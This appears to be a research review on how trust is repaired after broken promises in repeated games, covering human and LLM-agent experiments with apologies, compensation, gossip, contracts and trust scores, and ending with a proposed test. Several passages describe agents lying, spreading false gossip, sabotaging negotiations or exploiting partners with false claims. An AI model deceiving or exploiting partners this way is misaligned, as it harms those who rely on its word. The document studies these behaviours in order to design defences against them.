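Suppose two players have ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma left, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the victim of a betrayal will defect in all of them unless its partner persuades it otherwise. If the victim forgives a partner that intends to cooperate, that partner gains 2 points per round (3 instead of 1), or 20 in total. A partner that intends to betray the victim again in the next round gains only 4 points (5 instead of 1), because the victim then defects in every remaining round. If the victim demands 6 points as compensation before it cooperates, only the partner that intends to cooperate would benefit from handing them over.

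Compensation is less useful for telling honest partners from liars near the end of a game. With two rounds left, forgiveness is worth 4 points to both, so there is no payment that only the honest partner would make. A patient liar that plans to cooperate until the last round would also pay, although the victim would benefit from its cooperation in the earlier rounds.

Compensation also insures the victim against another lie. Believing one more lie would lose the victim 1 point, so a transfer of 1 point covers the loss. But that amount would not deter the liar, which would still come out 3 points ahead. The transfer must also arrive before the victim moves, since a promise to transfer points later is more cheap talk.

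People seem to find an apology more sincere when the offender gives something up to make it, and an apology that requires no sacrifice can provoke retaliation when attached to an unfair offer, according to earlier experiments summarised by Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025). A VoxEU column on the economics of apologies applies the same reasoning to excuses. Saying "it wasn't my fault" is easy and therefore weak, unless the speaker can prove it in a way that is hard to fake.

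### How people respond to a liar's new promise

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested messages meant to repair trust on 262 people in a seven-round trust game. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which turned it into $18. The partner was a script that returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round.

Half of the participants received a false promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds, and the other half received no message. Before round 3, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both or neither. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to the share of participants who passed the money, according to a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the choices:

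| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| New promise, after two lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| Apology, after two lies | −1 | +2 | +5 | +5 |
| Two lies, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |

A promise greatly sped up the recovery of trust when the partner had taken the money without lying. By round 6 the promise made little difference, because good behaviour alone had restored most of the trust. After two lies, the same promise had almost no immediate effect.

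However, the participants were slower to discount promises than these figures suggest. On average, they gave the partner another chance after one broken promise but not after two. Before round 2, when the deceived group had already seen the partner break one promise, the partner wrote "I'll really return $12 this time". People who read this were still more likely to pass the money than those who had received no message, by about 20 percentage points on average across the groups. The size of this effect is uncertain, because groups that had received identical treatment up to then differed by as much as 32 points.

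The apology expressed regret for "taking so much" but gave no explanation, offered no money and did not mention the next round. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a fuller apology might have worked. The result therefore does not show that apologies in general are ineffective.

They also conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception, but this long-term estimate is extrapolated from only a few rounds of good behaviour. Deceived participants were also more likely to have passed their money in the first two rounds (roughly 70% did, compared with under half of the others), so their lasting distrust may come partly from having lost more. However, the design made recovery easier than it often is, because participants who kept their money still learned what their partner would have returned.

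Promise-breakers try to repair trust without prompting. In the trust games reported in *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2012), 18.8% of the receivers whom investors trusted broke their promises. When the experimenters announced an unexpected second game, promise-breakers sent apologies and more generous promises. Investments were profitable on average in both games, but that average covers all investors, so it does not show that trusting a known promise-breaker was profitable.

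### What agents do after an apology

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about language models. The researchers paired copies of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in a prisoner's dilemma scored in penalty points, where lower is better. In the standard version, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 6 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the player who cooperated gets 10.

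The experimenters made up the first round and told the agents what each had supposedly chosen. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in up to 30 words. After seeing each other's messages, both chose their next move. In 7,680 of the 8,640 records, the prompt also described an invented earlier round and stated who had apologised after it. Another 480 records had no such history, and in the last 480, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty points.

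The case closest to a betrayal is the one in which one agent had defected while the other cooperated. The table gives the percentage of agents that cooperated next, when the exploiter had apologised in words alone:

| | Exploiter cooperates | Victim cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini reliably predicted that the exploiter would cooperate, but many victims defected anyway. They may not have believed the apology, or they may have been retaliating regardless of what the exploiter wrote, as in tit for tat. An apology from Mistral predicted cooperation about as well as chance.

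Ufeoshi and colleagues compare exploiters that apologised with those that did not only for Claude. When the exploiter did not apologise, only 41% of exploiters and 46% of victims cooperated. The invented history in the prompt may explain some of the difference between the two groups, because a friendlier history could have produced both the apology and the cooperation. Claude apologised about 70% of the time when the prompt stated that both agents had apologised before, and 23% when it stated that only the exploiter had.

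The agents' stated reasons did not reliably predict their next move. In the games with a history, when exploiters said they were acting to repair trust, both agents then cooperated in about 74% of Claude's games and 23% of Mistral's.

#### When the exploiter could pay

Each model played 30 games in which the exploiter could add compensation to its apology. The table covers only the games in which it paid something, and the last three columns give percentages:

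| | Games with a payment | Average payment | Exploiter cooperates | Victim cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60 | 3 | 3 |

The Gemini games provide the best evidence that victims respond to payment. The exploiters apologised in all 30 games and always cooperated afterwards. All 8 victims that received compensation cooperated, compared with 4 of the 22 that received none. This gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the exploiters chose when to pay, so something else about those games could have influenced the victims. Payment also did not predict the exploiter's next move, because exploiters that paid nothing cooperated just as reliably.

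GPT-5.5 paid compensation in all but one game, so its results cannot show what the payment added. It was also unusually forgiving. In the games with a compensation option, it defected after being the victim in only 2 of 60 cases, compared with 28 for Claude, 39 for Gemini and 59 for Mistral.

For Claude, both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 games after a payment, compared with 9 of 16 after an unpaid apology. Six of the compensated victims cooperated, and three of them suffered a second loss when the exploiter defected, though this sample is very small.

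With Mistral, the exploiter rather than the victim lost by trusting. It paid compensation in every game and then cooperated in 18, but the victim defected in 17 of those. Mistral's victims also apologised, although they had done nothing wrong. In the 30 games with no history and no compensation option, every such apology was followed by mutual defection.

#### Why payment did not guarantee cooperation

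The payments were too small to be strong evidence of sincerity. A liar that persuades its victim to cooperate and then defects avoids the 6 points it would have received for mutual defection (8 in the two other versions of the game). The average payments ranged from 3.5 to 5.0, so they would not have deterred a liar planning one more betrayal. The game also ended after the next move, and the payments did not affect any final score.

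Some agents may have confused the moves. Cooperation was always Option B, but several of Claude's messages proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A. In one game, Claude gave up 2 points, recommended that both choose A, and did so itself. This was scored as a defection after an apology, although Claude did what it had proposed. Swapping the labels in half the games would show how often this mistake accounts for a broken commitment.

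The harsh version of the penalties also gave agents little reason to return to mutual cooperation, because two agents that take turns exploiting each other average 5 points each, the same as two that cooperate. A victim that defects while its exploiter cooperates could therefore be taking its turn. Claude and Mistral cooperated less after apologising in this version than in the others, and Claude wrote in one message that the agents had "alternated who takes the hit".

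The study has other limits as evidence about broken promises. The exploiter in the invented round had defected but had not promised anything, so it was not apologising for a broken promise. Each model played only against copies of itself, with ten repetitions per condition. Only one move followed the messages, so the victim could not find out whether an exploiter that cooperated once would continue to do so. Because the agents chose whether to apologise and how much to pay, the results do not show what would happen if an experimenter assigned the same messages and payments at random.

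### Repair by action alone

A partner can also repair trust by changing its behaviour without saying anything. In the test described earlier from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, a Gemini agent resumed cooperating after its opponent cut the amount it took. The paper calls this cut an apology, but the opponent sent no message and the experimenters lowered the amount directly, so the changed action alone restored cooperation.

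That action also cost the opponent a lot of profit. A player's profit in this game is its own amount multiplied by the difference between 15 and the two players' combined amounts. When the agent takes the cooperative 3.75, an opponent earns 28.1 by doing the same, 31.6 by taking 5.625, as in the betrayal, and 21.9 by cutting its amount to 2.5. The betrayal therefore gained the opponent 3.5, whereas the conciliatory cut cost it 6.2 and raised the agent's profit by 4.7, in effect compensating the agent.

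The paper reports this test as a single sequence, not as an average over many runs. Its example of a cooperative prompt was written for another game and tells the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. If the prompt in this test was similar, the agent may have been following instructions when it retaliated and forgave.

### Forgiving words and forgiving moves

A victim's reply to an apology is as unreliable as the apology itself. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, altered the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B to make it more forgiving. They added multiples of the average difference in activity between forgiving and unforgiving answers while the model responded to new situations. In two of these situations, a trust-game partner had previously returned nothing, with or without an apology.

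As Sun and Zhang strengthened the change, another model rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving, but Qwen sent its partner less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and chose cautious amounts of around $30 out of $100. When Qwen had caused a partner to lose $100 and had to decide how much to pay it, a change towards altruism tripled the judge's rating but raised the payment by only half. Sun and Zhang tested one small model in single decisions, but the gap between what Qwen wrote and how much it gave is a good reason to score tests of restored cooperation by the agent's moves.

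### The liar that apologises twice

None of these experiments shows what a language model does when a partner breaks a promise, apologises, and then breaks its new promise. Research on how people respond to robots suggests two effects to look for. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that people respond less to apologies and promises as a robot's failures accumulate, and that their trust falls especially sharply when the robot breaks a promise it made to repair an earlier failure.

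A scripted partner could test this in 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. It promises to cooperate before every round but defects in rounds 5 and 10. Before rounds 6 and 11, it sends one of these messages, which the experimenter assigns at random:

| Message after each betrayal | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The usual promise and nothing else | How far trust returns without an apology |
| An apology and the usual promise | Whether the apology adds anything |
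| The same, with a transfer of 1 point | Whether a token payment is enough |
| The same, with a transfer of 6 points | Whether a payment large enough to deter a quick betrayal works better |

The main result is the difference between the agent's cooperation rates in rounds 6 and 11. An agent that learns from the record should respond less to the second apology without compensation than to the first. The tester should compare both rates with those for a partner that makes the same moves without sending messages. Another group should play with a partner that apologises but never promises anything, to separate the effect of the broken promise from that of the apology.

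A harsher script would defect in every round and apologise each time. Over 20 rounds, an agent that ignores the apologies after the first betrayal finishes with 19 points and the liar with 24. If the agent accepts one apology, it gets 18 and the liar 28, and if it accepts them all, it gets nothing and the liar gets 100. If the liar also paid the agent 1 point before each round after the first, an agent that always accepts would get 19 points, as many as the one that ignored the free apologies, but the liar would still get 81. The tester should therefore record the partner's gain as well as the agent's loss, because the agent's score alone would not show how much the partner gained by lying.

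## How to make an agent harder to exploit while it still cooperates

To be hard to exploit but still worth dealing with, an agent must lose little to liars, earn close to the full payoff with honest partners, and return to cooperation after an isolated defection. An agent that always defects meets only the first requirement. In the ten-round games described earlier, it earned one point more than tit for tat against a constant liar but 16 fewer with an honest partner. Because it never cooperates, it also cannot return to cooperation after an isolated defection.

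Tit for tat meets all three goals in these simple games, but getting a language model to do the same in more complicated situations is harder. Developers can change the agent itself or the conditions under which it deals with others.

### Contracts and mediators

An agent doesn't need to believe a promise if its partner would lose by breaking it. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. A lone defector then keeps 2 of its 5 points, and the cooperator gets 3. Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the partner does, while defecting earns 2 at most, so an agent with this contract can safely cooperate even with a known liar.

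A mediator can offer similar protection without payments. Each player may let the mediator choose its move, and both know in advance that the mediator will cooperate if both have delegated and defect otherwise. An agent that delegates earns 3 if its partner also delegates and at least 1 if not, so it never receives the sucker's payoff.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with two arrangements that rely on players' past behavior. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had recently done. The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which one to use.

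The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game in which both players moved at once, and the traveller's dilemma, in which the player naming the lower price takes a bonus from the other. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

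| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
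| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. It cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the other models almost always defected. Mediators helped GPT-4o less than they helped any other model, partly because it did not delegate consistently even when delegating was safe.

Contracts worked best on average, but they helped some models much more than others. Both versions of Gemini scored above 1, which must come at other players' expense because a contract only moves points between players. Claude earned less with contracts than with a mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts. Contracts remove the need to judge promises, but an agent still has to evaluate the terms before signing.

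Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. The average payoff was 0.59 with a fixed partner and 0.32 with changing ones, and it fell to 0.23 when players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. With changing partners, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, so a bad record did make them less likely to cooperate. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, whereas an agent with calibrated trust would normally cooperate more after good behaviour.

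Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn most. Average payoffs under repetition, mediators and contracts all rose to at least 0.99. The models did not change during the simulation. Users abandoned the weaker ones, so the higher averages do not mean that a weaker agent would do better. The players also could not exchange promises, so the experiment does not measure how well each mechanism protects a credulous agent.

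A contract that nobody enforces is only a promise, and in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents broke contracts when it suited them. Prompts that forbade breaches or stressed future dealings reduced breaches but often lowered payoffs substantially. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an outside enforcer must also know what the parties agreed. Its benchmark therefore compares several ways of recording an agreement, from ordinary language to more formal terms.

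### Gossip about past partners

When partners change, an agent can learn about a stranger from others that have dealt with that stranger before. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game. One agent could take a loss to give another a larger benefit. The same pair never met twice, so the recipient could not repay the donor, but it could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

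Agents alternated between giving and receiving. If a gift takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5, an agent can gain by donating when it values the next round at least a fifth as much as the current one. This holds if others give to agents with a good reputation and not to those with a bad one.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated. With it, donation rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. The rates are averages over five runs, and the three lowest varied widely between runs. When the agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as theory predicts. Some conventional models kept donating, which suggests that a selfish partner could exploit them.

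Agents can lie in gossip, just as they can in promises. Zhu and colleagues first added an agent that always defected and said nothing. Others donated to it less and less as they encountered it and read complaints about it. Then they added two defectors that praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, agents still earned more than these attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience. A newcomer has no experience to compare it with, so it is probably more vulnerable than these averages suggest.

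Replacing the gossip messages with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed that 1 meant good. Even with that convention, several models did worse than with full messages.

One way to limit false gossip is to track each reporter's accuracy. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a score of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*) for a reporter with *v* verified reports and *f* false ones. A new reporter starts at 2/3. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its score falls towards 1/3 but never below it, so it can keep some influence indefinitely. The proposed remedy is to penalise a false report more than a true one is rewarded. If each false report counted five times, for example, the same reporter's score would fall towards 1/11. Somebody must still verify enough reports to calculate the score.

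### Trust scores and the failure to use them

An agent that has accurate information about a partner may not act on it. Llama-4-Maverick, for example, rated its partners as liars but kept cooperating with them. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) reports the opposite failure, in which agents identified a saboteur but still rejected good offers from honest partners.

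Five agents negotiated over a project, and a deal needed four votes. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Each of the others had a private minimum score, and some were hard bargainers that held out for more. Every game had at least one possible deal that met all four honest agents' minimums. The same five agents played 20 games with different terms, each lasting up to 15 rounds.

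Sarker and colleagues had agents score their trust in one another from 0 to 1 after each game. They tested three scoring methods: the agent counted good and bad behaviour and a formula turned the counts into a score, the agent applied a fixed rubric, or the agent chose its own criteria. By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments in the main setting.

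These scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals in any test. They became useful when the prompt also explained how to use them in proposals and votes. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal for Grok 4.1 Fast, in groups with one hard bargainer. Without any scores, the figure was 45.5%:

| | Formula | Rubric | Own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without guidance | 35.5 | 37.0 | 45.0 |
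| The same scores with guidance | 66.0 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Guidance from the start | 68.5 | 58.0 | 68.5 |

The second row uses the same trust scores as the first, so the improvement of 16.5 to 30.5 points must come from how the agents used those scores. Sarker and colleagues call this lost potential the trust-agreement gap. In groups with two hard bargainers, the improvement was only 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

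Detecting the saboteur was not enough because a deal could survive only one rejection, and the saboteur usually cast it. Any honest agent that also held out for better terms then blocked the deal. In groups with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of failed games for Gemini 2.5 Flash with trust scores and in up to 48% for Grok. The agent casting the deciding vote usually distrusted the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases it recognised in its reasoning that the saboteur's rejection had made its own vote decisive.

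Guidance hardly changed Gemini's results, although Gemini's trust scores were often more accurate than Grok's. When Sarker and colleagues kept the guidance but fixed every score at 0.5, agents in three of four tests reached fewer deals than they did with no scores. Developers should therefore check that the scores are informative before telling an agent to rely on them.

The formula was the most consistent way to produce the scores. It also reduces the weight of older evidence by 10% after every game, so a bad game counts about half as much seven games later. This lets a partner recover from an isolated slip, which a permanent blacklist would not allow.

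### Training an agent to reciprocate

Training an agent only to maximise its own score can make it a worse partner, as it did with the bargainers that became less honest. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in three repeated games, where ordinary reinforcement learning led models from several developers to play selfishly, even when they had begun by cooperating.

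Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes how much credit the agent receives for each move. An advantage is the difference between how well a player did from a given round onward and how well it did on average in comparable games. Ordinary training makes a move more likely when the agent's own advantage, *A*, is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this credit instead:

credit = *A* + *βγ* × *B* × *S*

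Here *B* is the partner's advantage, and *S* is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. The number *β* controls the strength of the added term, and *γ* controls how quickly older rounds lose weight.

Suppose a generous move lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 2, and that *βγ* is 0.45, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment. If the agent has been doing well, with *S* at 2, the credit is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, so training encourages the move. If it has been doing badly, with *S* at −2, the credit is −2.3, so training discourages the same move. Over many games, the agent learns to help partners only while it is doing well.

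Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with copies of itself and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, it lost the first round and then defected.

Their most relevant game for promises is Trust-and-Split, in which players talk before dividing ten coins. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes every coin worth 10 points to its holder instead of 1. The players do best together if they reveal their hands truthfully and give all the coins to whoever values them more. The table compares average points per round for three trained agents:

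| Agent | With its own kind | Against a selfish agent | What the selfish agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on both players' total score | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but protected the agent much better against selfish partners. When paired with a selfish agent, the agent trained on the total score earned 10 points a round less than a selfish agent would have, while the Advantage Alignment agent earned only 1.3 less. However, the Advantage Alignment agent also took advantage of the fully cooperative agent, earning 44.9 points to its partner's 37.1.

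The selfish agents in this test usually told the truth about their hands and then tried to keep all the coins, so the table provides little evidence about resistance to lies. In a more informative second experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as possible from an unchanging partner. Against GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to claim, for example, that scissors beat rock, and its partner accepted the claim and gave up coins. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent could not gain by exploitation and ended up cooperating.

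Prompting worked less well than training. Telling the untrained model to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. Training was also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in selfish play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text. The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, which a developer can get in simulation but not from a stranger's agent.

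### Adjusting forgiveness inside the model

Developers can also alter a model's internal activity without retraining it, but Sun and Zhang found this unreliable with Qwen 2.5 7B. Making the model sound more forgiving could make it send less money, and in some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, changes meant to reduce forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving. Similar changes to altruism also damaged the model's writing when they were too strong, and its stated reasons stopped matching its choices.

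Adjusting what the model expects from others is a more promising way to reduce credulity. Sun and Zhang built a separate adjustment for these expectations, and it changed the model's predictions about other players more than adjusting the model's own altruism did. A developer might therefore be able to lower an agent's expectations without making it less generous. But the experiment measured predictions, not how the agent then treated a partner.

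Both adjustments also apply to every partner alike. They could make a credulous agent more suspicious, but there is little reason to expect them to help it distinguish partners that keep promises from those that break them.

### A four-partner acceptance test

This illustrative test uses the measures described earlier and is not an established benchmark. The agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against four scripted partners. The tester states that after each round there is a 95% chance of another, which gives an average of 20 rounds. The figures below assume exactly 20.

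| Partner | Script | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Plays tit for tat and truthfully states each move in advance | Points earned and cooperation rate |
| Constant liar | Always promises to cooperate and always defects | Exploitation loss and the liar's gain |
| One-time betrayer | As the honest partner, but breaks a promise in round 8 and cooperates in rounds 9 and 10 whatever the agent does | Rounds until cooperation returns and the level it reaches |
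| Apologising liar | As the constant liar, but apologises after every defection | Extra loss compared with the constant liar |

The total number of points then shows which kind of agent the tester has:

| Agent | Honest | Constant liar | One-time betrayer | Apologising liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every promise | 60 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Tit for tat, but accepts every apology | 60 | 19 | 59 | 0 |
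| Grim trigger | 60 | 19 | 41 | 19 |
| Always defects | 24 | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| Calibrated trust | 60 | 18–19 | 57–59 | 18–19 |

An agent that scores low against the liars may be credulous, or it may simply cooperate with everyone, which would produce the same first row. Repeating the match against the constant liar without messages separates the two, because a credulous agent then earns about 20 points while an unconditional cooperator still earns nothing. An agent that does well against the constant liar but badly against the apologising one is vulnerable to apologies.

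The tester can detect grim play only with the one-time betrayer, against which an agent that refuses to forgive loses 16 to 18 points. An agent with calibrated trust loses one or two points to each liar, which is about what it takes to find out whether a new partner is honest. Tit for tat earns the same scores without using promises, so the tester should also measure the message effect in the first round.

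A developer might require that the agent lose no more than 2 points to either liar and earn at least 57 points with each of the other partners. The tester should also look at individual runs, because an agent that believes everything in half its runs and plays grim trigger in the rest would average 49 points with the betrayer and 9.5 with each liar, which matches no row in the table. Every run should use the agent's deployment prompt.

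None of these partners builds a good record on small deals in order to break one large promise. Suppose the payoffs in round 15 were 20 times larger and a previously honest partner defected in that round. An agent with calibrated trust would probably cooperate and lose 20 points, as much as a fully credulous agent loses to the constant liar over the whole game. The agent could not have predicted the defection from the partner's record, so for a deal of that size it needs an enforceable contract or a payment in advance.
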